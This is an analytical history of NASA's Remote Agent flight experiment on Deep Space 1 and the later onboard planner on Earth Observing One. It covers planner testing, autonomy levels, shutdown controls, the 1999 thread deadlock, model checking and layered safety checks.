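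Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, point out that people could not intervene between the creation of a plan and its execution. Testing therefore had to guard against both an incorrect plan and the failure to produce any plan.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that the software's ability to create "new untested sequences" was a perceived risk. They addressed it with layered testing, running many cases on fast, simplified simulators and only a few on realistic testbeds, one of which allowed just ten tests in four weeks. Bernard and colleagues add that people can build confidence in complex behavior from confidence in its parts. For example, they say, the planner might never have handled a certain combination of asteroid pictures, but the team had tested how it would get each one.

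The planner's test record is strong evidence against relying on the correctness of individual parts. In the last four months before flight, after formal testing had ended, the team found many new problems. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but searched unproductively until it ran out of time. The tests had assumed that spacecraft turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. One problem depended on a combination of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the length of the turn to the first asteroid, and the time left before the next navigation period. The automatically generated tests had covered interactions between only two quantities at a time.

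A planner that runs out of time is less alarming than one that produces a dangerous plan. On a quiet cruise between planets, the probe could wait in standby while people dealt with the problem, though the same failure shortly before an orbit insertion could end the mission. The search would reject any plan that broke a rule in the model, so a dangerous plan was more likely to come from a missing or mistaken rule. The team filed 233 problem reports on the planner, of which about 45% concerned its model and fewer than 10% the search program. Bernard and colleagues found unexpected interactions between parts of the models especially hard to check, since people might have written those parts under conflicting, unstated assumptions.

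They also report that no method yet existed to characterize how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, which made it hard to specify the limits within which it was sure to act correctly. This weakens their claim that engineers could predict its behavior within such limits, as they do for fault protection.

For the flight, the team settled for a narrower guarantee. It designed a two-day scenario to avoid the harmful interactions, then checked what would happen if a fault forced a new plan at any of the scenario's 172,800 seconds. The team identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. From the results, it calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in total. It prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened. A new set of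 goals would have needed a new analysis.

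## The limits controllers set on Remote Agent

Deep Space 1 could carry untried software because NASA built the probe to test risky technology. It was the first mission of the New Millennium program, which flew new equipment so that later science missions would not have to be the first to depend on it. According to Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (1999) in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*, the program only needed to fly technologies that posed a high risk. Even losing the spacecraft would not necessarily count as failure if engineers could work out what had gone wrong with the new technology.

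The mission could succeed without Remote Agent. NASA's criteria required tests of five named technologies, including the ion engine and the navigation software, and of any three from a list of six others, which included Remote Agent.

### From flight software to experiment

Remote Agent's builders originally intended it to have a larger role. In May 1995, spacecraft engineers and artificial intelligence researchers from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center began work on a six-month prototype. After the prototype succeeded, Remote Agent became part of the planned flight software for Deep Space 1, and its builders joined the flight software team in December 1995.

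In March 1997 the project overhauled the flight software, basing the new version on code from the Mars Pathfinder lander. Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during the probe's cruise between planets. The project also told Remote Agent's builders to minimize their dealings with the flight team. Bernard and colleagues put the total cost of the effort at $8 million: $500,000 for the prototype, $4.5 million for its period as flight software and $3 million for the experiment.

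The separation meant that problems with Remote Agent could not delay the launch, but its builders learned some important details very late. The program first ran with the real flight software in November 1998, a month after launch, and it was about another month before it could make a plan and carry it out. It received 91 problem reports between January and April 1999. The project left Remote Agent out of both the software it launched and the complete replacement it sent up in February. Controllers uploaded Remote Agent in May, just before the test.

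### Six levels of autonomy

The builders wanted to show that a mission could adopt Remote Agent without handing over everything at once. They defined six levels of autonomy:

| Level | People on the ground | Planner on board | Executive on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send commands in real time | Not used | Not used |
| 2 | Write a command sequence | Not used | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | Prepare a plan and send it to the executive | Not used | Carries out the plan |
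| 4 | Prepare a plan and send it to the planner as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Carries out the plan |
| 5 | Prepare a plan with some goals not yet worked out | Completes the plan | Carries out the plan |
| 6 | Set the goals | Makes the plan | Carries out the plan |

At levels 1 and 2, people choose every command. At level 3, they can still read the whole plan before uplink, but the executive sets the exact times, breaks each task into commands and may try repairs. Level 4 adds a check against the planner's onboard model. From level 5 up, the plan includes activities that nobody on Earth has approved individually, and at level 6 people approve only the goals.

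The builders planned to start the flight experiment at level 3, to build confidence, and then move to level 6. They designed a scenario for each.

The first scenario would last 12 hours. The team would make the plan on the ground, where people could inspect it, and the executive and Livingstone, the diagnosis program, would carry it out. The probe would photograph asteroids for navigation but leave the ion engine off. It would also face a simulated sensor failure and run a short script of low-level commands to flip a switch.

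The second scenario would last six days, with onboard planning and about four days of thrust. It included several simulated faults, among them the stuck camera switch.

### Commands and corrections from the ground

Operators who chose level 6 could still give more detailed instructions. They could add a specific activity to the mission profile, the stored list of goals. The planner would treat it as another goal, check it against its model and add whatever else the activity needed, such as a turn or a warm-up. Operators could also have the executive run an ordinary file of commands. This gave them direct control without the planner's checks, because the planner's model did not cover the file's contents.

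In the six-day scenario, controllers would also send a command while the first plan was running to change the goals for the next planning period. The planner received its goals one period at a time, so the change would not disturb the plan already under way.

Later in the same scenario, the team would end the simulated camera fault, and controllers would tell Livingstone that the switch was working again. This message would correct Remote Agent's estimate of the spacecraft's state without stopping the software. Operators needed a way to do this because Livingstone could be wrong and they might know things about the spacecraft that its sensors did not show.

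Pell and colleagues report that the builders added these facilities after moving from the prototype to flight code and starting to work with ground operators. Controllers could update goals, parts of the model or the diagnosis while Remote Agent kept running, and the builders designed it to keep its records consistent after such updates.

Few people could have used the most important of these controls, the mission profile. Bernard and colleagues call writing one a "black art" that only one or two members of their own team had mastered, so the people with authority over the spacecraft's goals needed a specialist to set them. The team concluded that mission planners and operators had to be able to write goals themselves, and recommended graphical timelines and automatic consistency checks.

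### Shutting Remote Agent down

All communication between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through a small program called the RAX Manager. (RAX stands for Remote Agent Experiment.) The manager belonged to the ordinary flight software and had been on board since launch, seven months before Remote Agent itself arrived. It responded to three messages:

- "Start" made it unpack Remote Agent and give it control.
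- "Stop" ended the experiment in an orderly way.
- "Abort" killed the program if something abnormal happened.

At all other times the manager discarded any messages meant for Remote Agent, so the rest of the flight software worked the same way whether the experiment was running or not. To end the experiment, the manager cut off communication before stopping the program, so a malfunctioning Remote Agent could not keep issuing commands while it shut down. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

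Either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. The onboard option mattered because controllers could not always reach Deep Space 1. For example, the probe could not communicate while it pointed its camera at asteroids.

Since Remote Agent was supposed to repair faults itself, the builders had to keep it from competing with fault protection. They set it to react to slightly smaller deviations, so that it would normally respond first. If it did not solve the problem quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and take over. Livingstone could also request an end to the experiment if it recognized a failure outside the experiment's scope. To make this possible, the builders included in its model some switches and devices that Remote Agent never operated.

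Fault protection could act only on conditions it was designed to detect, and shutting down Remote Agent could not undo a command it had already sent. According to Bernard and colleagues, Remote Agent could therefore still endanger the spacecraft in two ways: by using too much memory, processing time or radio capacity, or by issuing an improper command. The team tested the first with a script that deliberately used up those resources. For the second, specialists in each part of the spacecraft reviewed records of the commands issued in the normal scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. These reviews did not cover every plan that Remote Agent might make after an unexpected fault.

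### A pyramid of testbeds

The most realistic testbeds were in heavy demand and could not run faster than real time, so the team did most of its testing on simpler machines and only a little on the realistic ones. Nayak and colleagues compare this arrangement to a pyramid.

| Testbed | Equipment | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simulators | About 269 of the planner, on each of six software releases |
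| Babybed | A faster, ordinary processor with the team's simulators | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| Papabed | A flight processor with the project's simulators and real flight software | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware and the project's simulators | 10, on each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware and the project's simulators | 2, on the final release |

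The team's simulators could skip idle time and finish the six-day scenario in less than an hour. The builders argued that results from the simple testbeds would hold on the more realistic ones because Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on all of them, with the same range of possible replies, and only the realism of the replies differed. But the argument depended on the team knowing that range, and it had underestimated how long the spacecraft could take to turn.

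Testing pieces one by one was very effective for the models used by the executive and Livingstone, which consisted largely of pieces that had little effect on each other. It worked less well for the planner, which has to fit all its activities into one schedule, so a change to one activity can cause trouble for another.

Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months, while Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports from April 1997 to April 1999. The numbers probably differ because developers often fixed bugs without filing a report. The formal tests took four half-time engineers six months, including time to build test tools.

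### Refusing late fixes

Until the end of 1998, the Remote Agent team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, anyone who wanted to change the code had to show a board of senior team members the bug and the exact lines they wanted to change, and the board voted. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project also set up its own board.

The Remote Agent board received 66 requests and rejected 18, or 27%. It became stricter over time, rejecting 8 of the last 20 and 6 of the last 10.

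Every fix could introduce a new bug elsewhere in a program that had already passed several rounds of testing. The team would have had to repeat the tests to check, and it had less and less time for that. The board could either fly a modified program with little evidence that it still worked as a whole, or fly the tested program with a known bug. When it chose the known bug, the team tried to avoid triggering it by restricting the scenario and the values the software would receive. In some cases the team wrote a flight rule to prevent the conditions that would trigger the bug.

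This policy was reasonable for a two-day experiment whose goals the team had chosen. It would be harder to apply to a long mission, because each unfixed bug reduces the number of situations in which operators can safely use the software.

### The project's late demands

In March 1999, two months before the flight, the project reviewed the six-day scenario and required two changes. Remote Agent could not switch the camera off after each use, because engineers worried about the effect on its temperature. It could run the ion engine for no more than about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid flyby in July. The scenario had called for switching the camera off three times, not counting the attempt that the simulated fault would block, and for thrusting about eight times as long as the new limit.

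The project's manager, David Lehman, had raised the general problem in August 1997, when the builders asked him what would convince a future mission to use Remote Agent. He pointed out that the people who write flight software are the last to hear about new requirements. Remote Agent put even more knowledge about the spacecraft into code, so he expected it to make this problem worse. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues answered that most of the models had stayed valid throughout because they described the spacecraft in general terms, and that late changes cost less than they would in ordinary flight software.

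The team's own list of lessons learned makes this answer less reassuring. The spacecraft's requirements and operating procedures kept changing, even after launch, and the team could not add the late changes to the models because each one would have meant repeating the tests. Models that are easy to edit are of little help if there is no time to test the changes.

The builders met the March demands by changing the scenario. They shortened it to two days and set goals that would produce only about 12 hours of thrust. In the six-day scenario, a simulated fault made the camera's switch appear stuck for part of the time. They now left that fault in place for the whole test, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. As an additional protection, the switch commands in Remote Agent's model never reached the real switch.

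Bernard and colleagues say that the project was impressed by how fast they produced the new scenario. Their speed shows that changing the goals could be quicker than changing the software.

### Why the planner's tests missed failures

The shorter scenario was harder to plan. The six-day version had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually fit in whatever was missing without undoing earlier choices. Without that spare time, it had to backtrack and sometimes reached its time limit while still searching. The project had limited the thrust to protect the asteroid flyby, which indirectly made the planner more likely to fail.

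The team's tests were poorly suited to finding this. They were variations on the 12-hour and six-day scenarios, generated so that every pair of values appeared together in at least one test. This method worked very well in 1998, when it led to most of the 211 problem reports filed on the planner. In 1999 the team submitted another 22 problems to the change board, and in nearly all of them the planner had run out of time.

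Some of those cases depended on more than two values at once. Suppose the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time until the next navigation period can each be short, medium or long. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they leave out 18 of the 27 possible combinations. If the planner fails only when the start-up and the turn are both long and the next navigation period is close, the tests will miss the failure unless they include that combination.

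The real quantities could take any value within a range, so a test was less likely to hit the problem by chance. Nayak and colleagues note that an equation relating the three quantities would have described exactly when the planner had trouble, but the program that generated the tests used no information about the structure of the planner's model. For the two-day scenario, the team later ran 88 tests that did use this information, and found two more bugs. The builders designed those tests by hand, and only after they had stopped changing the planner.

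### Rehearsals and predictions

The team held two rehearsals with the flight controllers. The first covered several hours of the 12-hour scenario and focused on starting Remote Agent, which required the controllers to prepare the probe's files and memory. The second covered the whole two-day scenario, and the controllers watched the key events and took breaks in between. In both, Remote Agent ran on the Hotbench and sent its data to the mission control center, where the team tested its monitoring displays and found shortcomings to fix.

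The controllers were least comfortable with the planner. To help them, the builders ran an identical copy on the ground, using data from the spacecraft and a connection to the Papabed. The copy could show roughly what the onboard planner would do if both had the same information. The team also listed the commands and activities it expected, so that the right specialists could be on duty.

On May 6, 1999, a fault unrelated to Remote Agent put Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, which used up the first of the three weeks set aside for Remote Agent, and the project took back the third to prepare for the asteroid flyby. With one week left, the project agreed to skip the 12-hour test, which was meant to build confidence, and start with the two-day scenario at level 6. Bernard and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the project had come to trust the software, but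 the project was also short of time, and the longer test would cover more of what the builders had promised to demonstrate.

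## The May 1999 flight test and its deadlock

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday, May 17, 1999, when the probe was nearly 120 million kilometers from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. The operators went straight to the two-day scenario because the 12-hour test had been dropped after an unrelated fault on May 6. Rayman (1999), the mission's chief engineer, recorded in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that they started the scenario with a single command, RX2DYX01. Confirmation reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. Remote Agent's builders watched around the clock, while the flight controllers concentrated on the key events.

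### An unexpected search

The planner started on its first plan almost at once, and the team followed its progress on a graph of search depth, which is the number of choices currently in force, against the number of steps taken. If every choice works, both numbers rise together and the graph is a straight diagonal. A line that keeps returning to the same depth means the planner is undoing its choices and may run out of time.

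The day before, the team had run the same scenario on the Papabed, a testbed with a flight processor. In flight, the planner backtracked far more than it had in that test, which alarmed the team because they believed that conditions on the probe and the testbed were practically identical.

The planner nevertheless produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues later found that the navigation software's file of asteroid targets was not the same on the probe as on the Papabed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. They concluded that its search was robust to last-minute changes in the goals. The episode is good evidence that the planner could handle this particular change, but it also shows that the team could not reliably predict its behavior from the ground. A copy of the planner is a good guide only if it has the same data as the original, and nobody had noticed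 that the files differed. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort closely resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

The scenario then ran as intended for most of a day. When the simulated fault made the camera's switch appear stuck on, Remote Agent replaced its plan with one that left the camera running. It turned the probe toward the asteroids, took the navigation pictures while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine.

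### The engine that stayed on

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realized that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down when expected. According to a JPL statement reprinted by SpaceDaily as *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the probe was healthy and some of Remote Agent's programs were still running, but the one that issued commands had stopped.

Fault protection could have shut Remote Agent down but did not, presumably because the probe was in no danger. Remote Agent's programs also sent regular "heartbeat" messages to show that they were running, but a program can run without making progress. The team noticed the failure because it knew what should have happened by then.

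The ground displays were of limited help. One tracked the executive's progress through the plan, but its developers had built it for debugging and had not designed it to handle missing messages from the probe. It gave some wrong information during the flight. The public could follow events on board through displays and automatic e-mails in plain English, which had about 2,000 subscribers. The team had designed the public displays only for the expected course of the experiment, including the simulated faults, so they did not accurately show the real problem.

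### Finding the cause from Earth

The team left Remote Agent running while they investigated. The executive could still accept low-level commands after its plan stalled, and controllers used them to request information about the program's state.

Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language and was then called Erann Gat, described the process much later in *LISP in Space*, an episode of the CoRecursive podcast. The engineers met in a conference room and agreed on a batch of commands, several layers of management approved it, and a trained operator sent it. The engineers first asked for a list of everything the program was running and what each part was waiting for. The problem was almost immediately obvious because one part was waiting for something that should already have happened.

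JPL's publicity gave the software more credit for diagnosing the bug than two other accounts do. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, says that Remote Agent helped by providing a list of possible reasons for the bug. In Garret's account and that of Bernard and colleagues, people requested the data and worked out the cause. Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, modeled the probe's hardware but not Remote Agent's own code.

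Controllers sent the command to halt the experiment at 4:10 p.m., about nine hours after they noticed the problem. JPL's 29-hour figure for the first run includes those nine hours. The team estimated that the run had met about 70% of its objectives.

Garret's recollections differ from the 1999 reports on what happened next. He says on the podcast that the team freed the stalled program by sending it the missing event, and that the scenario then continued. In his earlier essay *Lisping at JPL* (2002), he wrote that the team had been able to "debug and fix" the problem during the flight. According to the 1999 reports, controllers ended the run, and the corrected code never went to the probe. Those reports are more reliable on this point, because Garret calls his memory of the details fuzzy and recalls waiting an hour for each reply, although a radio signal took only about 14 minutes to make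 the round trip. His description of how the team chose and approved its commands is still useful, because the developers' reports contain little about it.

### Two threads waiting for each other

The executive did several things at once by running separate strands of the program, called threads. The processor could interrupt one thread at almost any point to run another. Some threads had to wait for others, and two of them did so by exchanging signals.

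A waiting thread wakes up when a signal arrives. A thread that is still busy would miss the signal, so the program also counts the signals. Before it waits, a thread compares the count with the last value it saw. If the count has gone up, the thread continues without waiting.

The error lay in the gap between checking the count and starting to wait. The following sequence, which uses illustrative numbers, shows how the two threads could become stuck.

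| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Signals sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the count, finds no new signal and prepares to wait | Is working | 4 |
| 2 | Is interrupted before it starts to wait | Sends A a signal | 5 |
| 3 | Is still interrupted | Finishes its work and waits for a signal from A | 5 |
| 4 | Resumes and waits for a signal that B has already sent | Is waiting | 5 |

Thread A will not check the count again until something wakes it. Only B can do that, but B is waiting for A, so the two threads are deadlocked. The deadlock results from a race condition, an error whose occurrence depends on which thread reaches a certain point first.

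The usual remedy is to put the check and the start of the wait in one critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. B's signal must then come either before both, in which case A reads the new count and continues, or after both, in which case A is already waiting and the signal wakes it. The programmer had left out the critical section.

Garret says he had designed the executive's language to make such errors impossible. According to him, the programmer could not get the language to do what he needed, so he called a lower-level function that bypassed its protections. Garret blames himself for never making clear that this was forbidden.

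### Why thousands of runs missed it

Bernard and colleagues say that the threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without the error occurring. Muscettola put the number of ground runs at about 3,000. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, software engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center, had studied the executive before the flight. Their paper *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed.

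A bug that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs. So either the team was extremely unlucky, or the deadlock was more likely in flight than on the ground. The second explanation is plausible because the bug depended on exactly when the processor switched threads, and the team had done most of its testing on simplified simulators, many of which ran on a faster processor. Havelund and colleagues say the tests had not anticipated the conditions that triggered the bug in flight.

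The team's testing priorities also contributed. It had focused its formal tests on the models that described the spacecraft and tested the programs that used those models only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues thought this reasonable for code that had worked unchanged for years, but Remote Agent also contained newer code. The failure occurred in the executive, although flight controllers had been least comfortable with the planner.

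### New goals, old code

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found the error, and it soon had a patch ready to send. To meet the remaining 30% of its objectives before the week ended, the team spent about 10 hours overnight designing a six-hour scenario and testing it with the patch on the Papabed. The scenario included thrusting, three simulated faults, and making a second plan while the first was still running.

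On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 project accepted the scenario but refused the patch, because the team had not tested the patch enough. The project preferred flying with a known bug to flying with new code, a choice Remote Agent's own change board had often made before the flight. The project also judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. In case it did, the team prepared and tested a procedure that would still meet most of the objectives.

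Refusing the patch was sensible because it might have introduced a worse error, while the consequences of the deadlock were now familiar. The estimate of the risk was less well supported because it relied on experience with the ground testbeds, where testing had just failed to reveal the bug. Remote Agent had stalled after at most 20 hours in flight. A rate of one deadlock per 20 hours would give about a one-in-four chance of another within six hours. A single failure supports only a very rough estimate, but it gives no reason to call the risk very low.

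Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, said in JPL's release that people on the ground would have needed days to write a new plan. Onboard planning saved work because the team only had to change the goals and the simulated faults. But the comparison leaves out what the team already had, including a tested model of the spacecraft and specialists who knew how to write the goals.

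### The second run

The new scenario began on the morning of Friday, May 21, and the deadlock did not recur. Over the two runs, Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults:

| Date | Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 17 | The camera's switch is stuck on | Made a new plan with the camera left on |
| May 21 | An electronics unit fails | Reactivated the unit |
| May 21 | A sensor fails | Identified the sensor, not the device it measured, as faulty |
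| May 21 | A thruster valve is stuck closed | Changed to a control mode that did not need the thruster |

A real fault interrupted the ion engine's start-up. The engine carried out one of the preparatory commands, but Remote Agent never received the message confirming this, so it stopped commanding the engine and continued with the rest of the plan. As a result, thrusting was the only planned activity Remote Agent did not carry out that day, according to the project's log, which SpaceDaily reprinted as *Truckin' With Hal In Deep Space* (1999).

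Nayak and colleagues, writing shortly after the flight, say that Remote Agent was correct to stop. That is fair given the information it had, but its information about the engine was wrong. Bernard and colleagues later reported that the message was lost somewhere between the ordinary flight software and the RAX Manager, the program that connected it to Remote Agent, and that nobody had determined why. Remote Agent received sensor information only when something changed, so one lost message could leave it with wrong information indefinitely. Sending the current values at regular intervals would have corrected the error. The builders knew of this weakness but had considered the fix outside the experiment's scope.

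The team announced that it had met 100% of its objectives. These were abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board, rejecting a low-priority goal that did not fit, replanning after a failure and accepting a correction from the ground. They did not require Remote Agent to finish either scenario. Thrusting on Friday was unnecessary because Remote Agent had already operated the engine on Monday night or early Tuesday, although it had failed to turn it off.

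The claim is accurate on those terms, but it is weak evidence of reliability. The builders had chosen the four simulated faults and prepared the software for them. Both unplanned problems were software faults, which Remote Agent had little ability to diagnose. People had to find the deadlock, and the lost message went uncorrected.

### The same error two years earlier

Havelund and colleagues had found almost the same error in another part of the executive in the spring of 1997. They used a model checker, a program that explores every state a piece of software can reach, including every order in which its threads might run. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary tests try only the orders that happen to occur. If a required property fails, the checker returns the sequence of steps that broke it.

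The checker they used, SPIN, could not read the executive's code, so they rewrote the relevant part by hand in SPIN's own language. They reduced about 3,000 lines to 500 by leaving out details and limiting the number of tasks. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking itself took about one more week. They tested two properties of the locks that tasks used to protect the conditions they needed:

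- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops being true, every task that depends on it is stopped.

SPIN found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

One of the errors was in a monitoring thread that compared the locks with the spacecraft's recorded state. The thread checked a count of events and, if nothing new had happened, went to sleep. If a condition failed between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, which the code that failed in flight also lacked.

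Their 1997 study did not cover that other code. Modeling even part of the executive had taken months of work, and the project treated the study as a test of the method, not as a required preflight check for Remote Agent. The finding could still have prompted a search for the same pattern elsewhere in the executive. Garret remembers that the team had a formal proof that the language's protections worked. Even if it did, the proof could not cover code that bypassed the language.

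After the deadlock, Havelund's group tested whether its tools could have caught the bug. It received the executive's source code on Friday, May 21, and gave itself the weekend. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a simplified version in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder, which translated the program for SPIN, found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

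The experiment is strong evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the bug beforehand, because the engineers already knew that a deadlock-like failure had occurred in communication between the planner and the executive. Some of them also recognized the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search.

Bernard and colleagues recommended formal checking of the executive and the other general-purpose programs, because future missions could reuse those programs and share the cost. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), Steve Chien of JPL found that teams building autonomous flight software still relied mainly on testing and code review. Formal checking remains hard to apply because modeling a spacecraft's resources and timing requires rare expertise, and there can be too many states for a computer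 to search.

### What the project trusted

Remote Agent's builders had taken the skipped 12-hour test as a sign of the project's trust. They saw another sign when the project accepted a new scenario the day after a failure in flight. Nayak and colleagues believed that NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems as a result.

A narrower explanation is that the project trusted code it had tested and its own power to stop the experiment. Rayman's log supports this. He justified the second run by writing that the bug posed an acceptable risk to the new test, which is a judgment about one six-hour run. The project could tolerate being wrong about Remote Agent because the probe was cruising between planets, a single command could end the experiment, and the mission could succeed without it.

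Still, the project accepted new goals after one night of testing but refused new code from the same night. If it had trusted only what it had tested at length, it would have rejected both. It evidently believed that the planner could turn unfamiliar goals into a safe plan, which was the central promise of Remote Agent's design. The week did not test the limits of that belief, because the project never had to decide whether to rely on Remote Agent for something that mattered to the mission.

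Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the test a technological success but "a political disaster" that won little lasting trust. He had long argued that the trouble began before the flight. In an essay quoted in lemonodor's *Lisp at JPL* (2002), he says that Remote Agent lost its place as the main flight software because an engineer told a large review meeting that Lisp, its programming language, was the main cause of the project's delays. Garret left JPL in frustration, so he was not a neutral witness, but he also admits that his bluntness had alienated experienced spacecraft operators.

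Garret also claimed that the experiment was the reason NASA had flown no autonomous mission since. That was wrong by 2012, when NASA had been using an onboard planner to run the satellite Earth Observing One for years.

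## Onboard planning as routine work on Earth Observing One

Earth Observing One photographed the ground from an orbit 705 kilometers high. NASA launched the satellite in November 2000 to test new land-imaging instruments, and by January 2002 it had exceeded all its goals and begun an extended mission. JPL engineers and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which operated the satellite, then installed the Autonomous Sciencecraft software. It first planned and took images in January 2004 and became the satellite's main planning and control software that November. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2015) wrote that the software had been flying for a decade.

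### From one image to the next

The software could examine an image on board and change the satellite's plan in response. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, give a timed example from May 7, 2004, involving Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The satellite photographs Erebus |
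| 13:50–14:18 | The software copies the image from the data recorder into memory |
| 14:18–14:47 | It analyzes the image and detects increased heat |
| 14:47–15:03 | The planner adds a second observation of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 15:58 | A summary reaches the ground |
| 20:10 | The satellite photographs Erebus again |

The camera recorded 220 bands of the spectrum, but the onboard computer could process only 12 of them. Most of the detectors applied simple thresholds to these bands. The volcano detector counted hot pixels and compared the total with that of an earlier image, while others distinguished water from land or ice, or detected clouds. After a detection, the software sent the planner a new goal. It could discard images that showed nothing of interest to save radio time.

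Under the old routine, the second picture would have come 12 to 26 days after the first. Operators could get a picture of an important target sooner, but only with a lot of work.

People still made most of the choices. Scientists picked the target, the detector and the threshold. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the team had to upload any follow-up observation in advance, because people on the ground calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and where it should point. For the Erebus test, the permitted follow-ups were observations of Erebus and Stromboli.

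The team wanted to give broader instructions, such as photographing a flood on every pass until the water receded. But the time of a pass, predicted two weeks ahead, could be off by a couple of seconds, and a typical image took only eight seconds to record.

Chien, Knight and colleagues put the normal response time at about an hour and were developing faster software. JPL has since flight-tested Dynamic Targeting, a project also led by Steve Chien. Its first test, described in *Orbital Recon Use of AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), aimed to avoid photographing clouds.

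### Repairing a plan

The onboard planner was called CASPER, for Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning. It used iterative repair, which starts from an existing schedule and removes its conflicts one at a time.

If two activities overlap and together need more power than the satellite has, CASPER identifies the conflict and the period it covers, then changes the schedule, for example by moving or deleting one of the activities. It then checks the schedule again, because the change may have caused another conflict, and repeats the process until none remain.

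Remote Agent had to build each new plan from scratch, which took 50 to 90 minutes. CASPER could keep the parts of the schedule that a change did not affect. In the Erebus example it took 16 minutes, although the two spacecraft posed different problems and CASPER's builders had simplified its model to make it run quickly.

Repairing one conflict at a time can delete an observation that rearranging more of the schedule would have saved. CASPER could search for better schedules, but the team gave the satellite a simpler procedure that deleted observations to resolve conflicts and later tried to fit them back in. This took less computing and made the planner's behavior easier to predict.

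Memory was a tighter limit. A week's work included about 100 observations and 50 radio contacts (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*). A fully detailed weekly plan would have needed about 224 MB, but CASPER had 32 MB, so it kept a rough plan for the week, filled in the details about six hours ahead, and deleted past activities.

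CASPER also compared its predictions with the satellite's actual state as the plan ran, which could cause errors. If the executive switched a device on shortly before 10:00 to allow for a delay, CASPER could count the device's power use twice, once as current use and once as the use it expected from 10:00. It might then delete an activity to cover a shortage that did not exist.

### Layers of safety checks

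The planner passed its activities to an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), which expanded them into commands and checked each one before sending it to the satellite's original flight software. That software still had its own fault protection. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, show how the layers guarded against two dangers:

| Layer | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Instruments are exposed to the Sun |
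|---|---|---|
| Ground staff | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches off an instrument that has been on too long | Blocks a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state |

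To find the limits, the team read the satellite's operating documents and had the planner recreate command sequences from past observations. If the planner ordered two commands differently from the original, the model might be missing a rule. Specialists in each part of the satellite also listed possible hazards, and the team added every safeguard it could build with reasonable effort.

The layers were less independent than they appear in the table. Chien and colleagues report that the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model, so a mistake in that model could get past both the planner and the executive. The team also omitted several of the executive's checks for time-critical commands because fresh data about the satellite did not arrive fast enough, so the executive ran those commands more like an ordinary command sequence.

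The autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor, so a crash would normally lose images but not disable the main computer. Operators could use a gateway program to block all the software's commands or shut down all or part of it. They had five to eight radio contacts a day, of about ten minutes each, so they could usually intervene within hours.

### Turning it on in steps

Unlike Remote Agent's builders, the Earth Observing One team had time to increase the software's autonomy in steps:

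- **March 2003:** The satellite ran the cloud detector.
- **May 2003:** The executive ran on board.
- **July 2003:** The satellite carried out plans that software had made on the ground.
- **October 2003:** The onboard planner opened and closed the instrument covers, took a calibration image and sent down data.
- **January 2004:** The planner scheduled and took science images.
- **March to May 2004:** Image analysis on board selected later targets.

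The team sent up the planner's goals a few hours before each of these tests and restarted the recorder's processor with its original software afterward. When testing the deletion of cloudy images, the team used a dummy step in its place so that people could see whether the software had judged the image correctly.

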